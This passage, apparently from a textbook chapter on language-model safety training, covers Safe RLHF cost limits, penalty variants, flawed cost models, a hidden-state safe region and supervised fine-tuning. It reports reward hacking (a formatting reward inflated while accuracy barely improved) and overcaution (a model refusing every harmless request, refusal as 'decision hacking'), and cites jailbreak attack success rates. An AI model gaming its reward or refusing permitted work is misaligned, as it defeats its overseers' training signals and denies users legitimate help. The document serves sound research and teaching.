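d is a safety margin, so a larger d makes the limit stricter. The algorithm then treats C as if it were a known cost and uses a Lagrange multiplier to meet the limit. Unlike in the robot tasks, costs here can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. With d at 0, for example, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9.

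Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. In each round they collected answers from the current model, had people label them, and trained new reward and cost models before training the language model. From the second round, they also searched for requests that still drew harmful answers and added them to the data. On the test requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared the models' answers head to head. The Elo rating based on these comparisons rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer the final model to the original in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

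These gains come from new data as well as from the multiplier. To isolate the multiplier's effect, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed penalty weights. They call using a fixed penalty "reward shaping". Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the same for harmlessness. According to GPT-4, the language model used to judge the answers, weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as the adjustable multiplier. The researchers tried no weights between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

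### Later versions and a fixed alternative

Later work has kept reward and cost separate but changed how the cost limit works. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that also take images as input. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses oscillation in multiplier methods. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation. It also lists several other methods. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the problem with supervised learning.

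Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed weight, but they penalise only the part of the average cost that exceeds the budget:

maximise over π: E[ R ] − λ max(0, E[ C ] − d)

In their notation d is the budget, as in the earlier sections. This small change avoids the ties that defeat an ordinary fixed penalty. In the three-route example with a budget of 0.5, an agent that takes S with probability x now maximises

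6 + 4x − λ max(0, x − 0.5).

Up to x = 0.5, taking S more often incurs no penalty. Beyond that point, each extra unit of x adds 4 and the penalty subtracts λ, so the equal mixture is the only best policy for any λ above 4. An ordinary penalty could not make the mixture the only best policy because it applies to each crossing separately, whereas this one depends on the policy's average.

Pandit and colleagues also bound the excess cost. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a policy within the budget incurs no penalty and scores at least 0. The best policy for the penalised problem must score at least as well, so its penalty is at most R_max and its excess cost is at most R_max/λ, where λ is the penalty weight. Their theorem states the same bound for rewards as low as −R_max, but the rewards of two policies can then differ by 2R_max, so the weight would have to be twice as large to guarantee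 that bound. In their experiments, they chose a moderate weight by trial and did not calculate R_max, so the guarantee does not extend to the models they trained. It also applies only to the average of an estimated cost, so it cannot rule out individual harmful answers or errors in the estimate.

Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 requests, including some designed to get round safety training. They found it more harmless in 677 cases and less harmless in 455. They found it more helpful in 602 and less helpful in 503. The rest were ties. Pandit and colleagues had replaced the cost model as well as the multiplier, so this comparison does not show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

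### Errors in the learned cost

They replaced the Safe RLHF cost model because they found that it flagged harmless answers containing alarming words. One answer told a novelist that a character could not realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. The cost model scored this answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also flagged a refusal that called an attack "dangerous and unethical". Of 1,000 answers written by the Safe RLHF model, the cost model marked only 94 as safe. People confirmed that at least 714 were safe, so the cost model wrongly flagged more than 600.

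These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Dai and colleagues, whose cost models classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly on their own test data. Differences between the datasets may explain part of the gap. Pandit and colleagues took their test requests from their own collection, which includes many harmless answers containing sensitive words, and trained their own cost model on similar material.

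They also offer a mathematical explanation. With k answers to a request, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons could overwhelm the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero. The loss that Dai and colleagues published does not have this imbalance, because it includes two label terms, one for each answer, with every comparison. If the labels and rankings are consistent and each answer can have any score, the best-fitting scores are negative for every safe answer. A neural network has less freedom than this, so it may still make the mistake, but the number of comparisons alone does not explain it.

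Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model as a plain classifier of safe and unsafe answers, but Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined model did. The content of the training examples may matter more than the form of the loss.

A policy does not always learn its cost model's mistakes. On XSTest, a set of 450 requests that includes harmless ones with alarming words, the Safe RLHF cost model gave the Safe RLHF model's answers 0.07 out of 1, while people gave them 0.89. The policy may have avoided the cost model's mistakes because adding a constant to every cost only makes the limit stricter and leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

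Errors in a learned reward model do more damage when the language model can score higher by exploiting them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a close fit to human judgements is not enough, because training searches for high-scoring answers and may find ones the reward model wrongly scores well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a better reward model. In an experiment with charts in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward for correct formatting rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times.

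The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety ratings had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. The data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, so the reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers had to add bad refusals to the data and retrain to get the version in the earlier table, which still refused 15% of safe requests.

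Dai and colleagues repeated the labelling, which helps because people then judge the kinds of answer the current model produces. It does not make the task easier, though. Their cost model classified 95.6% of answers correctly in the first round but 84.5% in the second, after the researchers began adding requests chosen to expose weaknesses.

### Needless refusals

A chatbot that refuses a request is much like a car that stays parked, because a refusal contains no harmful instructions. Suppose an answer earns 1 for helpfulness, a refusal earns 0, and a harmful answer also incurs a penalty of 20. The model should then refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 5%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers this threshold to 1%. The model will refuse many harmless requests unless needless refusals also carry a penalty or it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

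Mu and colleagues observed this effect when they set the weights on their rules by hand. These weights generally led to more needless refusals than the fitted ones, although they could also make the model safer. Changing the share of training requests that called for a refusal had a similar effect, with a clear trade-off between safety and needless refusals.

More recent studies report the same problem. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "decision hacking" for when a model exploits an uneven reward by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists overly cautious answers as one example of reward hacking.

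OpenAI has since moved away from treating refusal as the main safe response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as general information without usable instructions, so the model has options between full compliance and refusal. The paper reports that GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer than the earlier model o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, had less severe failures and gave more helpful answers. The two models differ in other ways, but the paper also reports gains in controlled experiments.

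### A safe region inside the model

Chen and colleagues apply the cost at a different point. As a language model reads and writes, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Their method, SaP, learns which hidden states are safe. It passes each one through a small extra layer to obtain features f, and defines the safe region by K inequalities:

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ, for k = 1, …, K.

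Each inequality defines a flat boundary, and together these boundaries enclose a convex region. Training pushes texts labelled safe inside every boundary and texts labelled unsafe outside at least one.

The idea comes from CoCoRL, the method by Lindner and colleagues that draws a convex hull around safe demonstrations. Computing a hull is impractical for hidden states with thousands of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues train a classifier instead. Their method, SaP, therefore needs examples labelled unsafe, whereas CoCoRL uses only safe behaviour. SaP also lacks CoCoRL's proof that everything inside the region is safe.

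Before the language model produces a token, the algorithm checks whether the hidden state is inside the region. If it isn't, the algorithm looks for the smallest change that would bring it back, and the model continues from the altered state. The model's weights stay the same.

Chen and colleagues tested this against nine kinds of attack designed to make a model give harmful answers. They trained the region on examples from the three most effective kinds for each model. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Steering the answers hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but using the same region to refuse requests reduced Ministral's score from 63.4% to 28.5%.

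However, steering often made Ministral's answers to attacks incoherent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from harmless but useless nonsense, which a multiple-choice test of ordinary questions would not reveal. Higher classification accuracy also didn't always mean better steering. On Llama2, an ordinary neural network classified 97% of the examples correctly, compared with 91% for SaP, but was less effective for steering.

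Chen and colleagues needed 20 to 30 boundaries for all kinds of harm together. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, found that far fewer can be enough for a single category of harm. They first learned features that are mostly zero for any given text, then trained a separate region for each of 14 categories. On a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, two boundaries worked best for 12 categories, and accuracy was roughly 95% to 99%. The test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, and the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to get past the boundaries.

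### Imitating safe answers

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which is the language-model version of copying an expert and needs no score. Developers collect requests with suitable answers and train the model to make each token of those answers more probable.

Someone still has to judge which example answers are safe. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes having another language model write the examples, with an instruction to analyse how and why each request is harmful. These answers are more varied than a standard refusal. The researchers do not assume they are safe, so they remove faulty ones and check samples from each category of harm.

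Mu and colleagues' results make it possible to compare imitation with a reward. They trained a smaller model on example answers first and then used reinforcement learning with the written rules. The table gives automatic gradings on requests that were not in the training data. (Two column headings in the published table appear to be swapped, so these figures follow the paper's text.)

| Training | Prohibited content | Needless refusals |
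|---|---|---|
| Helpful examples only | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| Safe examples added | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with rules added | 5.5% | 6.3% |

Imitation removed nearly two thirds of the prohibited content, but about one answer in ten was still unsafe, and needless refusals became much more common. Reinforcement learning then reduced both kinds of error. Some of the safety gain came from the ordinary helpfulness reward, perhaps because it encourages politeness. But a model trained on the safe examples and then rewarded only for helpfulness was less safe than one also rewarded for following the rules.

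The test requests were new but came from the same categories as the training requests. Wider gaps in coverage are likely to cause more problems. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that the results of supervised safety training depend on what the dataset covers. The model being trained also matters. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that STAR-1, a set of safe answers produced with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, improved safety more in a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 than in IBM's Granite. The paper suggests that the answers were closer to what the DeepSeek model already tended to write. Another dataset, SafeChain, slightly lowered a model's score on explicit content, from 0.52 to 0.49.

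Some developers therefore use imitation only to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a short first stage that trains the model on example answers to 1,000 harmful requests. The examples are meant to show the model how to reason about safety before it answers, so they do not have to be perfectly safe. The researchers stop this stage early so that the model's answers stay varied, which gives reinforcement learning a wider range of behaviour to reward or penalise.
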